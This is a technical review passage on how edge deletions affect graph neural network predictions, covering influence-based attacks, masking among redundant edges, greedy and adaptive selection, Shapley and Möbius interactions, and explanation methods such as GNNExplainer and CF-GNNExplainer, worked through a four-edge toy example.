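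The most plausible explanation is that the teams computed the influences on different models. Chen and colleagues used SGC, which meets the formula's assumptions, and transferred the chosen edges to a GCN. Heo and colleagues applied GIF to a four-layer GCN, which doesn't meet those assumptions. They also chose the penalty on the GCN's weights from values between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-7}$, and the older estimates should be least reliable when the penalty is weak. The figure of 80.6 per cent therefore shows that the formula fails when applied directly to a deep network, and isn't a replication of the SGC attack.

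The attacks also differed in the edits they allowed. The SGC attack could only delete edges, and it ranked all of them. Heo and colleagues allowed insertions and deletions, but sampled only 10,000 candidate insertions at random, about 0.3 per cent of the missing edges on Cora, so their attack may have missed many damaging insertions. Missed insertions can't fully explain the difference in damage, since an attack that found the same deletions as the SGC attack would presumably have done similar damage.

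The two studies may also differ in whether they retrained the model after the edits. Chen and colleagues retrained SGC after each deletion when they attacked SGC itself, and their scores estimate the effect of retraining. Heo and colleagues describe their attacks as white-box, meaning the attacker can see the model, but they don't specify whether they retrained the GCN before measuring accuracy. Retraining would also affect the PR-BCD baseline, because PR-BCD in its basic form optimizes edits for fixed weights.

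The lead over PR-BCD is also small. With 5 per cent of the edges changed, accuracy on Cora was 78.4 per cent under the new method and 78.7 per cent under PR-BCD, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.9. The difference was clearer on CiteSeer, at 65.1 and 66.4 per cent. Finding out which influence method identifies the more vulnerable edges would require giving both the same GCN and the same candidate edges, and then retraining. One of the two should use SGC as its surrogate, as in the original attack.

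### Removing many edges at once

An attack on 5 per cent of Cora's edges changes about 271 of them together, but an influence score describes one edit at a time. Chen and colleagues tested how well their estimates hold up for groups. They drew random sets of 2, 10, 50, 100, 200 and 350 edges from Cora, 5,000 sets of each size, and retrained after deleting each set. The estimates still correlated highly with the actual changes, but they became less accurate as the sets grew, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the method underestimates the effect of removing a group. (They describe the points in their plots as moving downward, with the actual change on the vertical axis. The real change in loss was therefore lower than the estimate, which is an underestimate of its size only if the deletions reduced the loss.)

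The simple average from the start of the derivation shows why group estimates tend to be too small. Removing $k$ of $N$ values shifts the mean by $kd/(N-k)$, where $d$ is the distance between the mean of the removed values and the overall mean. The influence formula gives $kd/N$, which is 15 per cent too small for 21 of 140 training points and 0.7 per cent too small for a single point. This calculation doesn't carry over to deleting edges, which replaces training points and leaves $N$ unchanged, but the old Hessian still becomes less accurate as more representations change.

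Adding up separate scores introduces another error. Two deleted edges that share an endpoint both change its degree, and their joint effect on the representations isn't the sum of their separate effects. When one edge masks the other, each may even score near zero while the pair has a large effect. Computing the representations with the whole set deleted and applying the formula once avoids part of this error, because only the response of the weights is then approximated. Heo and colleagues do this for the parameter shift, but they still compute the message-propagation term for a group by summing over single edges.

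Their estimates still tracked the measured changes fairly well for insertions. With 100 random edges added to Cora at once, the correlation between the predicted and measured changes in validation loss was 0.84. Kumar and Hemachandra found a correlation of about 0.76 for large groups of removed nodes. Both correlations could be this high even if every estimate were too small by the same factor. Such an error doesn't affect the ranking of groups, but predicting whether a target flips requires the actual size of the drop in its margin.

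Random groups are also an easier test than the groups that an attack selects. Most random edges have little influence, whereas an attack picks the edges with the highest scores. The error bound is weakest for these edges because they change representations most, and some of them rank high only because the formula overestimated their influence. Once the attack has chosen a set, a single retraining run gives its true effect, so the estimates save time in the search but there is little reason to rely on them for the final measurement.

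## When one edge hides the importance of another

If two edges carry the same information to a target, deleting either one may change nothing, because the other still supplies it. A test that deletes one edge at a time then gives both edges a score of zero, even if deleting the pair would flip the prediction. Recomputing the scores after each deletion doesn't always help.

A constructed example with four edges shows the problem. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ each equal 1 if the edge from that neighbour to the target is present and 0 if it is absent. The model predicts class 1 if

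$$s=2\max(a,b)+0.5c+0.5d-1.5$$

is positive. The other class always scores 0, so $s$ is also the margin.

A GNN needs only one nonlinear unit to compute this score. Suppose it adds up its messages without dividing by the degree, and neighbours $a$ and $b$ send identical messages. The unit $\max(0,\,1-a-b)$ then equals 1 only if both edges are missing, and

$$s=0.5+0.5c+0.5d-2\max(0,\,1-a-b)$$

gives the same score for every combination of edges. The weights stay fixed throughout, so the drops in the table are fixed-model effects.

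| Edges removed | Score | Drop in margin |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 | – |
| $a$ or $b$ | 1.5 | 0 |
| $c$ or $d$ | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| one of $a$, $b$ and one of $c$, $d$ | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| $c$ and $d$ | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| $a$ and $b$ | −0.5 | 2.0 |

With a budget of two, ranking the edges by their single effects selects $c$ and $d$, which leaves a score of 0.5. A greedy search selects the same pair, because after it removes $c$, removing $d$ still lowers the score by 0.5, while removing either $a$ or $b$ alone doesn't change it. Removing both $a$ and $b$ would have flipped the prediction. The greedy search flips it only after deleting all four edges, because its third removal takes just one of $a$ and $b$ and leaves the score at 0.5.

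### Joint influence, masking and greedy failure

*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) provides terms for this problem. It studies which observations to delete from a data set to change a regression estimate the most, but its definitions apply to any function $H(S)$ that measures the effect of removing a set $S$, including the drop in margin. A most influential set of size $k$ is a set of $k$ elements with the largest possible $H(S)$.

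A set has joint influence if its effect exceeds the sum of its members' single effects:

$$J(S)=H(S)-\sum_{i\in S}H(\{i\})>0$$

For $\{a,b\}$ this is $2-0=2$, and for $\{c,d\}$ it is $1-1=0$. An element is masked if it belongs to a most influential set of size $k$ but is not in the top $k$ when elements are ranked by their single effects. Both $a$ and $b$ are masked at $k=2$. Greedy failure occurs when greedy search finds a set of size $k$ with a smaller effect than the best set of that size. In the example, the greedy set has an effect of 1.0 and the best set has an effect of 2.0.

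The problem is older than GNNs. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) traces it to work on outliers in regression by Belsley, Kuh and Welsch in 1980 and by Atkinson in 1986. Belsley and colleagues also suggested addressing it by deleting one outlier at a time and refitting the model after each deletion.

Konrad and Kuschnig show how a greedy search can fail, using five points and a fitted line. The task is to delete the three points that change the slope the most. Point A has the largest single effect, so the greedy search deletes it first. It can then reach only six of the ten possible sets of three, those that contain A. The best set is the three leftmost points, which don't include A. Each of them has a smaller effect than A on its own, but deleting all three makes the line flat.

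A is in the top three of the single ranking, so at least one of the leftmost points must fall outside the top three and is masked in the ordinary sense. The formal inequality in the paper's appendix is stricter, because it requires $k$ elements outside the best set to have larger single effects. The paper's own five-point example can't satisfy this with $k=3$, since only two points lie outside the best set. The four-edge example can satisfy it because $c$ and $d$ both outrank $a$ and $b$.

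### Why single effects don't add up

In regression, one can write the effect of deleting a set exactly. For a line through the origin with slope $\hat\beta$, Konrad and Kuschnig show that

$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{-S}=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}x_ir_i}{\sum_{i\notin S}x_i^2}$$

where $r_i$ is point $i$'s residual, the vertical distance from the original line. The numerator is a sum over the deleted points. The denominator is what remains of the data's spread, and it shrinks with every deletion, so each deletion increases the effect of the others.

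When points are duplicated, the joint effect of deleting them can be much larger than the sum of their single effects. Suppose a line through the origin is fitted to two copies of the point (10, 10) and two of (1, −1). Its slope is $\sum x_iy_i/\sum x_i^2=198/202\approx0.980$. Deleting one copy of (10, 10) lowers the slope only to 0.961, because the other copy keeps it close to 1. Deleting both lowers it to −1, a change of 1.980, while the two single effects add up to 0.039.

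Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, call this amplification. For $c$ identical copies of a point in a linear regression, they prove that deleting all of them has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of deleting one. Here $h$ is the point's leverage, which measures how strongly its own label determines the model's prediction for it. Each copy of (10, 10) has a leverage of 100/202, or about 0.495, so the ratio is about 102. It grows without limit as $h$ approaches $1/c$.

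The opposite can also happen, and Hu and colleagues call it cancellation: deleting two points has a smaller effect than deleting one of them. Their formula for a pair contains both phenomena. Let $A_i$ be the change in a chosen prediction when the model is refitted without point $i$. Then

$$A_{ij}=\frac{(1-h_i)(1-h_j)(A_i+A_j)+h_{ij}C_{ij}}{(1-h_i)(1-h_j)-h_{ij}^2}$$

The cross-leverage $h_{ij}$ measures how much the label of one point affects the model's prediction for the other, and $C_{ij}$ contains the terms that mix the two residuals. If $h_{ij}=0$, the effects add. Otherwise, $h_{ij}^2$ makes the denominator smaller, which amplifies the joint effect, but $h_{ij}C_{ij}$ can have the opposite sign and cancel part of it.

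A ranking by single deletions can select the right set even when the effects of those deletions don't add up. The two copies of (10, 10) are the only points whose deletion lowers the slope, so the ranking selects the right pair but underestimates the effect of deleting both. The earlier toy model, in which the target averages its neighbours' values, behaves the same way. For any fixed number of removals, the best choice is the neighbours with the highest values, and ranking neighbours by the drop each causes when removed alone puts them in that order. For the ranking to select the wrong set, as in the four-edge example, the redundant elements must also rank below others.

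Some redundancy comes from the choice of output. If two edges each add 5 to a margin of 10, their effects on the margin add exactly. But a logistic function turns margins of 10, 5 and 0 into probabilities of 0.99995, 0.993 and 0.5, so removing either edge alone lowers the probability by less than 0.01, while removing both lowers it by about 0.5. Measuring the margin avoids this, but it doesn't remove redundancy inside the network, such as that between $a$ and $b$.

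### Rescoring after each removal

The stepwise remedy, now usually called adaptive greedy selection, recomputes the scores after each removal, as Nettack does. It works well when removing one element makes another harmless to remove. Replace the maximum in the four-edge example by a minimum:

$$s=2\min(a,b)+0.5c+0.5d-1.5$$

Edges $a$ and $b$ could now be two links in a chain that carries one message to the target from two hops away. Removing either link blocks the message and lowers the score by 2. Ranking edges by their individual effects therefore selects both, but the score stays at −0.5 after the second removal. Rescoring the remaining edges after removing $a$ gives $b$ an effect of zero, so $c$ is selected instead. Removing $a$ and $c$ lowers the score to −1.0, the lowest that any pair can produce.

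Hu and colleagues prove a related result for pairs of points in linear regression. They assume that every label except those of two noisy points is an exact linear function of the features, and they measure the model's prediction at a weighted combination of the two noisy points. Suppose deleting either noisy point raises the prediction, but deleting both raises it less than deleting the stronger one alone. Adaptive greedy selection then finds the best set of at most two points if that set contains the stronger noisy point. The proof uses the fact that, after the first deletion, the rescored effects rank the remaining candidates in the same order as the joint effects do.

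The proviso is essential because the search can't undo its first choice. Hu and colleagues point out that clusters of identical points can violate it, because the strongest single point may lie outside the cluster that makes up the best set. The original four-edge example also violates it, since greedy search starts with $c$ or $d$ and the best pair is $\{a,b\}$. The 63 per cent guarantee for greedy search doesn't apply either, because it requires diminishing returns. Here, removing $b$ has no effect while $a$ is present but lowers the score by 2 once $a$ is gone. Greedy search achieves half of the best possible drop, and if the coefficient of $\max(a,b)$ were 20 instead of 2, it would achieve a twentieth.

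### Experiments on data dropping

Hu and colleagues compared adaptive greedy selection with a single ranking on three tasks: a linear regression on concrete strength, a logistic regression on simulated waveforms, and a small neural network that classified handwritten digits. For each of 50 test points, they used each method to choose training points to delete, retrained the model, and measured how far its output for that test point moved. Adaptive selection had the larger average effect on all three tasks at every set size they tried.

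A synthetic experiment suggests where the gain comes from. Among 1,000 points, Hu and colleagues placed two clusters of 50 with noise in opposite directions. The two methods did about equally well until the budget reached 50, the size of one cluster, and then adaptive selection did clearly better. Rescoring is slow, however. For the neural network, the evaluation took about 28 hours even with shortcuts such as choosing five points per step and continuing training from the previous weights. The comparison doesn't show how close either method came to the best set, because finding that set would have required an exhaustive search.

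Huang and colleagues set a more practical test for linear regression. Each of their data sets contains a small group of points, at most 1 per cent of the total, whose deletion reverses the sign of a coefficient. A method passes if deleting the points it selects also reverses the sign. In one synthetic test, 1,000 points follow a falling line, but ten others far up and to the right change the overall slope from −0.99 to 0.52. The table covers three synthetic and three real data sets, and gives running times for a simulated data set of 75,000 points and 50 variables.

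| Method | Tests passed (of 6) | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence estimates, ranked once | 1 | 0.03 s |
| Exact single effects, ranked once | 2 | 0.05 s |
| Influence estimates, rescored | 5 | 63 s |
| Exact single effects, rescored | 6 | 76 s |
| NetApprox, based on linear programs | 5 | 3,590 s |

Such cases occur in ordinary data. In a sample of 340 house sales, deleting three sales changed the estimated effect of a pool's area on the price from 208 to −7 dollars per square foot. Both single rankings missed these three sales, but both rescoring methods found them. Rescored influence estimates failed only when a single extreme point pulled the fitted line so close to itself that its residual and its estimated influence were both nearly zero.

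These results make greedy search look safer than the four-edge example does. One reason is that Huang and colleagues only needed a set that reverses the sign, and a greedy set can do that without being the best. They also looked for natural data on which rescoring exact effects fails and found none, although others had constructed adversarial cases. Konrad and Kuschnig looked for the best set, and greedy selection sometimes missed it in simulations small enough for exhaustive search. In seven trials of microcredit, small loans to poor households, greedy sets often differed from the best ones but usually had almost the same effect. An exception was the trial in Mongolia, where the best set changed abruptly at one set size. Greedy search kept adding to its earlier choices and fell further short of the best set's effect.

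None of these experiments used a GNN. They all measure the effect of retraining after deleting data points, and each deletion removes one term from the training loss and leaves the others unchanged. The closest equivalent in a graph is dropping a node's training label but keeping the node and its edges. In a linear GNN trained with squared error, this would be the same as deleting a data point from an ordinary regression, so the pair formula would hold exactly. The theorems don't cover deleting an edge, because that changes the representations of several nodes at once.

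### Testing pairs and groups

Testing every pair of edges solves the four-edge example in six runs of the model. This is often practical when the model's weights are fixed, because only edges near the target can affect its prediction. If there are 40 such edges, they form 780 pairs, 9,880 triples and 91,390 sets of four. Testing all the sets of four takes about a minute and a half at a millisecond each, but 25 hours if each test requires a second of retraining.

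But a search limited to pairs misses redundancy among three edges. If another edge $e$ carries the same message as $a$ and $b$, the first term becomes $2\max(a,b,e)$, and removing any two of the three changes nothing. One could instead group neighbours that send similar messages and delete each group. This follows from the result on duplicated points, where the largest joint effects come from clusters of similar elements. Grouping would find $\{a,b,e\}$ in one test, but would miss elements that are redundant for the model but not similar to each other.

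For a single regression coefficient, Konrad and Kuschnig avoid the combinatorial search altogether. Let $w_i=x_ir_i$ and $c_i=x_i^2$ be point $i$'s contributions to the numerator and denominator of the deletion formula. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Start with a guess $\eta$ for the largest achievable effect.
2. Select the $k$ points with the highest values of $w_i+\eta c_i$.
3. Set $\eta$ to the actual effect of deleting those points, and return to step 2 until the selection stops changing.

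The term $\eta c_i$ accounts for how much a point amplifies the effect of the others, which a ranking by single effects largely ignores. The selected set is provably the best of size $k$. On simulated data with a million points, choosing 100,000 of them took under 0.2 seconds. The method works because the effect is a ratio of two quantities that each change by a fixed amount per deleted point. The margin of a nonlinear GNN generally does not have this form.

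### Optimizing the edges jointly

Whether an attack based on projected gradient descent finds a masked pair depends on how the model responds to fractional edges. The two formulas for the four-edge score agree when every edge is fully present or absent, but differ in between. Under $2\max(a,b)$, slightly reducing both $a$ and $b$ immediately lowers the score, and does so faster than reducing $c$ and $d$. The optimizer therefore shifts its budget towards $a$ and $b$.

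In the version with $\max(0,\,1-a-b)$, this term stays at zero until $a + b$ falls below 1. The gradient with respect to $a$ and $b$ is therefore zero at the intact graph, and an optimizer that starts there uses its whole budget on $c$ and $d$. If it instead starts with $a$ and $b$ at 0.4 and $c$ and $d$ at 0.6, the gradient with respect to $a$ and $b$ is no longer zero, and it finds the right pair. Running such an attack from several starting points can therefore reduce the risk of masking, but does not eliminate it.

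### Shapley values and interactions

The methods so far measure an edge's effect in the intact graph or in a graph with a few edges missing. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, averages the effect over every possible set of other edges. Let $v(T)$ be the score when only the edges in $T$ are present, and let $N$ be the set of all $n$ edges. The Shapley value of edge $i$ is

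$$\phi(i)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\Big[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\Big]$$

This is the average amount that edge $i$ adds to the score when the edges are added one at a time in random order. In the four-edge example, edge $a$ adds 2 if it comes before $b$ and nothing if it comes after. Each case occurs in half of all orders, so $\phi(a)=1$, and by symmetry $\phi(b)=1$. Edges $c$ and $d$ each add 0.5 in every order. The four values sum to 3, the difference between the intact score of 1.5 and the score of −1.5 without any edges.

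The values reveal that $a$ and $b$ matter, but not that they are redundant. That requires an interaction, which compares what two edges add together with what they add separately:

$$\Delta_{ab}(T)=v(T\cup\{a,b\})-v(T\cup\{a\})-v(T\cup\{b\})+v(T)$$

$\Delta_{ab}(T)$ is −2 whichever of $c$ and $d$ are in $T$, because the first term of the score contributes $2-2-2+0=-2$ and everything else cancels. The Shapley interaction of $a$ and $b$ is a weighted average of $\Delta_{ab}(T)$ over all sets $T$ of other edges, so it is also −2. Every other pair has an interaction of zero.

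Ranking edges by Shapley value selects the right pair in this example, but it isn't a reliable way to choose which edges to remove. With a budget of one, it selects $a$ or $b$, and removing either alone doesn't change the score, while removing $c$ would lower it by 0.5. With the third redundant edge $e$, the Shapley values of $a$, $b$ and $e$ are each 2/3, still above 0.5. With a budget of two, the ranking selects two of these three edges and leaves the score unchanged, although removing $c$ and $d$ would lower it by 1.0.

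To get from interactions to removal effects, one needs a version that separates the contribution of each set from those of its subsets. These are called Möbius interactions:

$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

In the four-edge example, $m(\{a\})=m(\{b\})=2$, $m(\{a,b\})=-2$ and $m(\{c\})=m(\{d\})=0.5$. The score with a given set of edges present is the sum of $m$ over all subsets of that set, including the empty set, for which $m=-1.5$. Removing a set $S$ therefore lowers the score by the sum of all terms that contain at least one member of $S$. For $a$ alone this gives $2-2=0$, and for $a$ and $b$ together it gives $2+2-2=2$. Once all the terms are known, one can calculate the effect of any removal without running the model again.

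A negative interaction often means that two edges are redundant. But a score of $-2ab$ also has an interaction of −2, and removing either edge raises that score by 2. These edges aren't substitutes, because they lower the score only when both are present. To tell this case from redundancy, one also has to look at the effect of removing each edge alone.

### Exact interactions for a GNN

Computing these quantities from their definitions takes $2^n$ runs of the model, about a million for 20 elements and a billion for 30. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) introduces GraphSHAP-IQ, which reduces the number of runs for graph classification and regression. It treats nodes rather than edges as the elements. To mask a node, it replaces the node's features with the average over the graph and leaves every edge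 in place.

The method uses the limited reach of message passing, which is $L$ hops in a GNN with $L$ layers. Suppose the model sums or averages the nodes' final vectors and then applies a linear output layer. The output is then a sum of terms, each of which depends on one neighbourhood. A set of nodes can have a nonzero Möbius interaction only if a single neighbourhood contains all of them, so the method only has to run the model on such sets. The number of runs is at most

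$$\sum_{i}2^{|N_i^{(L)}|}\ \le\ n\cdot2^{\,n_{\max}}$$

where $N_i^{(L)}$ is the set of nodes within $L$ hops of node $i$, itself included, and $n_{\max}$ is the size of the largest such set.

In a chain of 30 nodes with a one-layer network, every neighbourhood has at most three nodes. Only 116 sets of nodes fit inside a neighbourhood: the empty set, 30 single nodes, 57 pairs and 28 triples. The model therefore runs 116 times instead of about a billion. On a real molecule with 30 atoms, Muschalik and colleagues needed 7,693 runs. With one or two layers, fewer than 100,000 runs were enough for many molecules with more than 100 atoms.

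The saving depends on the graph being sparse. An atom has only a few bonds, but a paper in a citation graph can have dozens of neighbours. A node with 30 neighbours produces $2^{31}$ subsets, about two billion. For graphs that are too dense, Muschalik and colleagues offer an approximation that ignores interactions above a chosen size. It works best when most interactions involve few nodes.

The restriction to a linear output also matters. If the output layer squared the sum of two node vectors, for instance, the result would include their product, which would link nodes from different neighbourhoods. When Muschalik and colleagues trained a network with a nonlinear output, they found interactions between nodes that no single neighbourhood contained. The restriction should matter less for node classification, because the prediction depends on one neighbourhood, without pooling. The neighbourhood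 still has to be small, because 40 nodes within reach of the target would require about a trillion runs.

The theory allows other kinds of masking as long as elements outside a neighbourhood don't affect it. The same idea could therefore apply to edges, but each neighbourhood would also have to include the edges that matter only through degree normalization.

### Redundancy in trained GNNs

It is unclear how often edges mask each other in trained GNNs. In the single-deletion tests on Cora, about 14 per cent of predictions flipped when the target node lost one of its own edges. The other 86 per cent include both predictions that no deletion could flip and predictions protected by redundant edges, which can't be distinguished by deleting one edge at a time.

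Some evidence comes from interactions between nodes. In the networks that Muschalik and colleagues trained on molecules, joint effects were often the largest. For a molecule with a benzene ring, the strongest positive interaction involved all six carbon atoms of the ring. In pyridine, which has a similar ring with one nitrogen atom, pairwise interactions among the five carbons lowered the score for the benzene class, especially between carbons on opposite sides. These negative values could reflect redundancy or joint evidence against the class. Each value also combines the pair's own interaction with shares of larger ones.

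In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) measured pairwise interactions more systematically. For every pair of nodes, they averaged the same difference $\Delta_{ij}$ over subgraphs with a given number of nodes. On two collections of small molecules, the strongest interactions were in small subgraphs before training and shifted towards medium-sized ones during training. A pair's interaction in the intact graph may therefore be a poor predictor of its interaction after other nodes are removed.

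However, Wu and colleagues report the strength of interactions as an absolute value, which doesn't distinguish redundant pairs from complementary ones. They average over subgraphs before taking the absolute value, so a pair that is redundant in some subgraphs and complementary in others can appear not to interact at all. For predictions about single nodes, they measure the effect of only one other node at a time and therefore don't measure redundancy between two such nodes.

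More indirect evidence comes from attacks on Cora-ML, where a greedy version of the block search lowered accuracy slightly more than joint optimization did. That would be surprising if masked pairs offered many better attacks. But those attacks could also insert edges, and an attacker who can add a damaging edge has less need to find two redundant ones to delete. A direct test would keep the weights fixed, take the predictions that survive the deletion of any one edge, and delete pairs and triples of the target's own edges. A target with ten edges has only 45 pairs and 120 triples, so for most nodes in a citation graph this would take less than a second.

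## Explanation methods and what they rank

Explanation methods for GNNs also score edges, but the highest-ranked edges may not be the vulnerable ones. Most of these methods select a small part of the graph that is enough to preserve the prediction, while vulnerable edges are those whose removal breaks it. The two sets of edges can differ when several edges carry the same information.

### GNNExplainer

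Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, proposed a method that explains one prediction of a trained model, whose weights stay fixed. For a target node, it starts from the computation graph $G_c$, the part of the graph that the prediction depends on. It then looks for a small subgraph $G_S$ that has the highest mutual information with the label $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y)-H(Y\mid G=G_S)$$

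$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the same for every subgraph, so the best subgraph is the one for which the model's prediction is least uncertain.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee that a subgraph keeps the original prediction. In the four-edge example, the score for class 1 is $s=2\max(a,b)+0.5c+0.5d-1.5$, and the other class scores 0. With all four edges, $s=1.5$ and class 1 has a probability of 0.82. With no edges, $s=-1.5$ and the probability falls to 0.18. The predicted class changes, but the entropy stays the same. The version of the objective that Ying and colleagues optimize in practice avoids this problem by maximizing the probability of the predicted class $\hat y$.

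There are too many subgraphs to try each one, so GNNExplainer learns a soft mask:

1. Give every edge in $G_c$ a number $M_{ij}$, and use the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to turn it into a weight between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply the adjacency matrix by these weights and run the model on the result.
3. Compute the loss, and change the numbers $M_{ij}$ by gradient descent to lower it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then drop the edges with low weights. The remaining edges are the explanation, and their weights provide a ranking.

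With its two penalties, the loss is

$$-\log P\big(\hat y\mid A_c\odot\sigma(M)\big)+\lambda\sum_{ij}\sigma(M_{ij})+\mu\sum_{ij}h\big(\sigma(M_{ij})\big)$$

where $A_c$ is the adjacency matrix of the computation graph and $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The $\lambda$ term penalizes large explanations. In the last term, $h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is highest at $p=0.5$ and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes each weight towards a clear yes or no. A second mask can select node features in much the same way.

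The next table gives the loss for the four-edge example under two size penalties. Every weight is 0 or 1, so the last term is zero.

| Edges kept | $-\log P$ | Loss with $\lambda=0.3$ | Loss with $\lambda=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| $a$, $c$, $d$ | 0.20 | 1.10 | **0.35** |
| $a$, $c$ | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| $a$ | 0.47 | **0.77** | 0.52 |
| none | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 |

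With the larger penalty, the best explanation is $a$ alone. Deleting $a$ changes nothing, because $b$ still supplies the same message. With the smaller penalty, the best explanation is $a$, $c$ and $d$. Deleting all three leaves a score of 0.5, which does not flip the prediction. In both cases $b$ gets a weight of zero, although every deletion that flips the prediction must include it. Edge $b$ could also replace $a$ in any row, and which of the two the method keeps may depend on the random starting values of the mask.

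Ying and colleagues write that a node is a good counterfactual explanation if removing it strongly lowers the probability of the prediction. But their objective evaluates the model only on what the mask keeps, never on the edges left after deleting the explanation. As *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) states, mutual information captures the sufficiency of an explanation.

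The fractional weights are another source of error. Duval and Malliaros (2021), in *GraphSVX*, describe the problem of introduced evidence, in which a continuous mask deforms the adjacency matrix and adds meaning that the original graph didn't have. The previous section gave two formulas for the four-edge score that agree on every real graph, but with $a$ and $b$ both at 0.5 and the other edges at 0, one gives −0.5 and the other 0.5. Soft masks therefore have the same relaxation gap as projected gradient descent.

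### PGExplainer and SubgraphX

GNNExplainer learns a new mask for every prediction. PGExplainer, from *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), instead trains one neural network that produces masks for many predictions, which makes each new explanation much faster. For an edge between $i$ and $j$, the network reads the GNN's node representations and outputs a number $\omega_{ij}$. During training, it samples the edge's weight as

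$$e_{ij}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\omega_{ij}+\log u-\log(1-u)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. When the temperature $\tau$ is low, nearly every weight is close to 0 or 1, and a higher $\omega_{ij}$ makes 1 more likely. The loss again rewards preserving the prediction and penalizes size, as *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes.

PGExplainer draws each edge independently, which changes its answer in the four-edge example. If neighbours $a$ and $b$ have identical representations, its network must give their edges the same score, so it can't keep one and drop the other. Giving both a low probability is risky because some draws would lose both. With $\lambda=0.3$ and draws of exactly 0 or 1, the expected loss is lowest when PGExplainer keeps $a$ and $b$ with a probability of about 0.76 each and drops $c$ and $d$. Deleting the top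 two edges then flips the prediction. PGExplainer finds this pair as a side effect of its design, since it has the same aim as GNNExplainer.

SubgraphX, from *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021), scores whole subgraphs by their Shapley values. It explores them with Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more of its trials on branches that have scored well. In the example, the scores for pairs of edges are 2 for $\{a,b\}$, 1.5 for $\{a,c\}$ and 1 for $\{c,d\}$, so SubgraphX selects $\{a,b\}$, the pair whose removal flips the prediction. Scoring $a$ and $b$ together avoids the masking between them, but a third edge with the same message would bring the masking back.

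### Sufficient sets and counterfactual sets

A set of edges is sufficient if the model still predicts the same class when only those edges remain, and counterfactual if deleting them changes the predicted class. The four-edge example has two minimal sufficient sets, $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$, and one minimal counterfactual set, $\{a,b\}$.

A counterfactual set must contain at least one edge from every sufficient set, because any sufficient set left intact would still support the prediction. This makes it a hitting set of the sufficient sets. The minimal counterfactual sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets, and the same holds with the roles reversed.

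This relation holds only for deletions, and only if both definitions use the same weights, the same collection of edges and the same way of removing them. The prediction must also be monotone, meaning that if some edges preserve it, adding back other edges from the original graph never changes it. If deleting $R$ left a sufficient set intact, the prediction would stay the same by monotonicity, so a set $R$ that flips it must contain an edge from every sufficient set. Conversely, if $R$ contains an edge from every sufficient set, no sufficient set remains intact, so the prediction flips.

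Real GNNs need not be monotone, and even the toy model that averages its neighbours' values isn't. In that model, the target has the value 0, and its neighbours $a$, $b$ and $c$ have the values 3, 1 and −2. Edge $b$ is sufficient because keeping it alone gives $(0+1)/2$, which is positive. Yet deleting only $a$ flips the prediction even though $b$ remains, because $c$ then outweighs $b$.

Monotonicity is unnecessary under a stricter definition of sufficiency, which requires the prediction to stay the same whichever of the other edges are present. Edge $a$ meets this definition but edge $b$ no longer does, and the hitting-set relation holds again. But checking the stricter definition takes up to $2^n$ runs of the model for $n$ other edges, whereas checking the ordinary one takes a single run.

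The relation makes a sufficient set useful even to someone who wants to break the prediction, because if the conditions hold, every successful deletion includes at least one of the set's edges. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea. It deletes edges only from the subgraph that SubgraphX returns, then adds edges that are typical of another class according to a link-prediction model. This restriction saves time, but one sufficient set may not contain a whole counterfactual set. If the subgraph were $\{a\}$, no deletion within it would flip the prediction, so a flip would depend on the added edges.

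### CF-GNNExplainer

A counterfactual explainer searches directly for a small change that flips the prediction. Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, did this for node classification using only deletions. A matrix $P$ of zeros and ones multiplies the adjacency matrix $A_v$ of the target's neighbourhood, and each zero in $P$ deletes an edge. For a one-layer GCN, the altered model is

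$$g(P)=\mathrm{softmax}\big[\bar D^{-1/2}(P\odot A_v+I)\,\bar D^{-1/2}XW\big]$$

The degrees in $\bar D$ come from the altered graph, so this is a structural deletion. Adding $I$ after the mask preserves the self-loops, and the trained weights $W$ don't change.

The method can't take gradients through zeros and ones, so it keeps a real-valued matrix $\hat P$. An edge survives if the sigmoid of its entry is at least 0.5. Every entry starts at 1, where the sigmoid is 0.73, so the search begins with the full graph. It then minimizes

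$$-\mathbb 1[\text{class unchanged}]\;\mathcal L_{\text{NLL}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{dist}}$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{NLL}}$ is the negative log-probability of the original class. It has a minus sign in front of it, so minimizing the loss makes that class less likely. Once the predicted class changes, the indicator sets this term to zero, leaving only the distance penalty, which is the number of deleted edges. The method records every counterfactual it finds over a fixed number of steps and returns the one with the fewest deleted edges.

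The search determines the size, so the user doesn't have to choose it in advance. Lucic and colleagues adapted existing subgraph methods to this task and tried various sizes, but these methods didn't produce valid and accurate counterfactuals. This fits the four-edge example, where $\{a,b\}$ isn't the best answer to GNNExplainer's objective under any size limit.

Gradient search can still miss the smallest counterfactual set, as a projected-gradient attack can. With one formula for the four-edge score, the gradient for $a$ and $b$ is zero at their starting weights of 0.73, so the search never finds that deleting both would flip the prediction. A small counterfactual set may therefore exist even when the method returns nothing.

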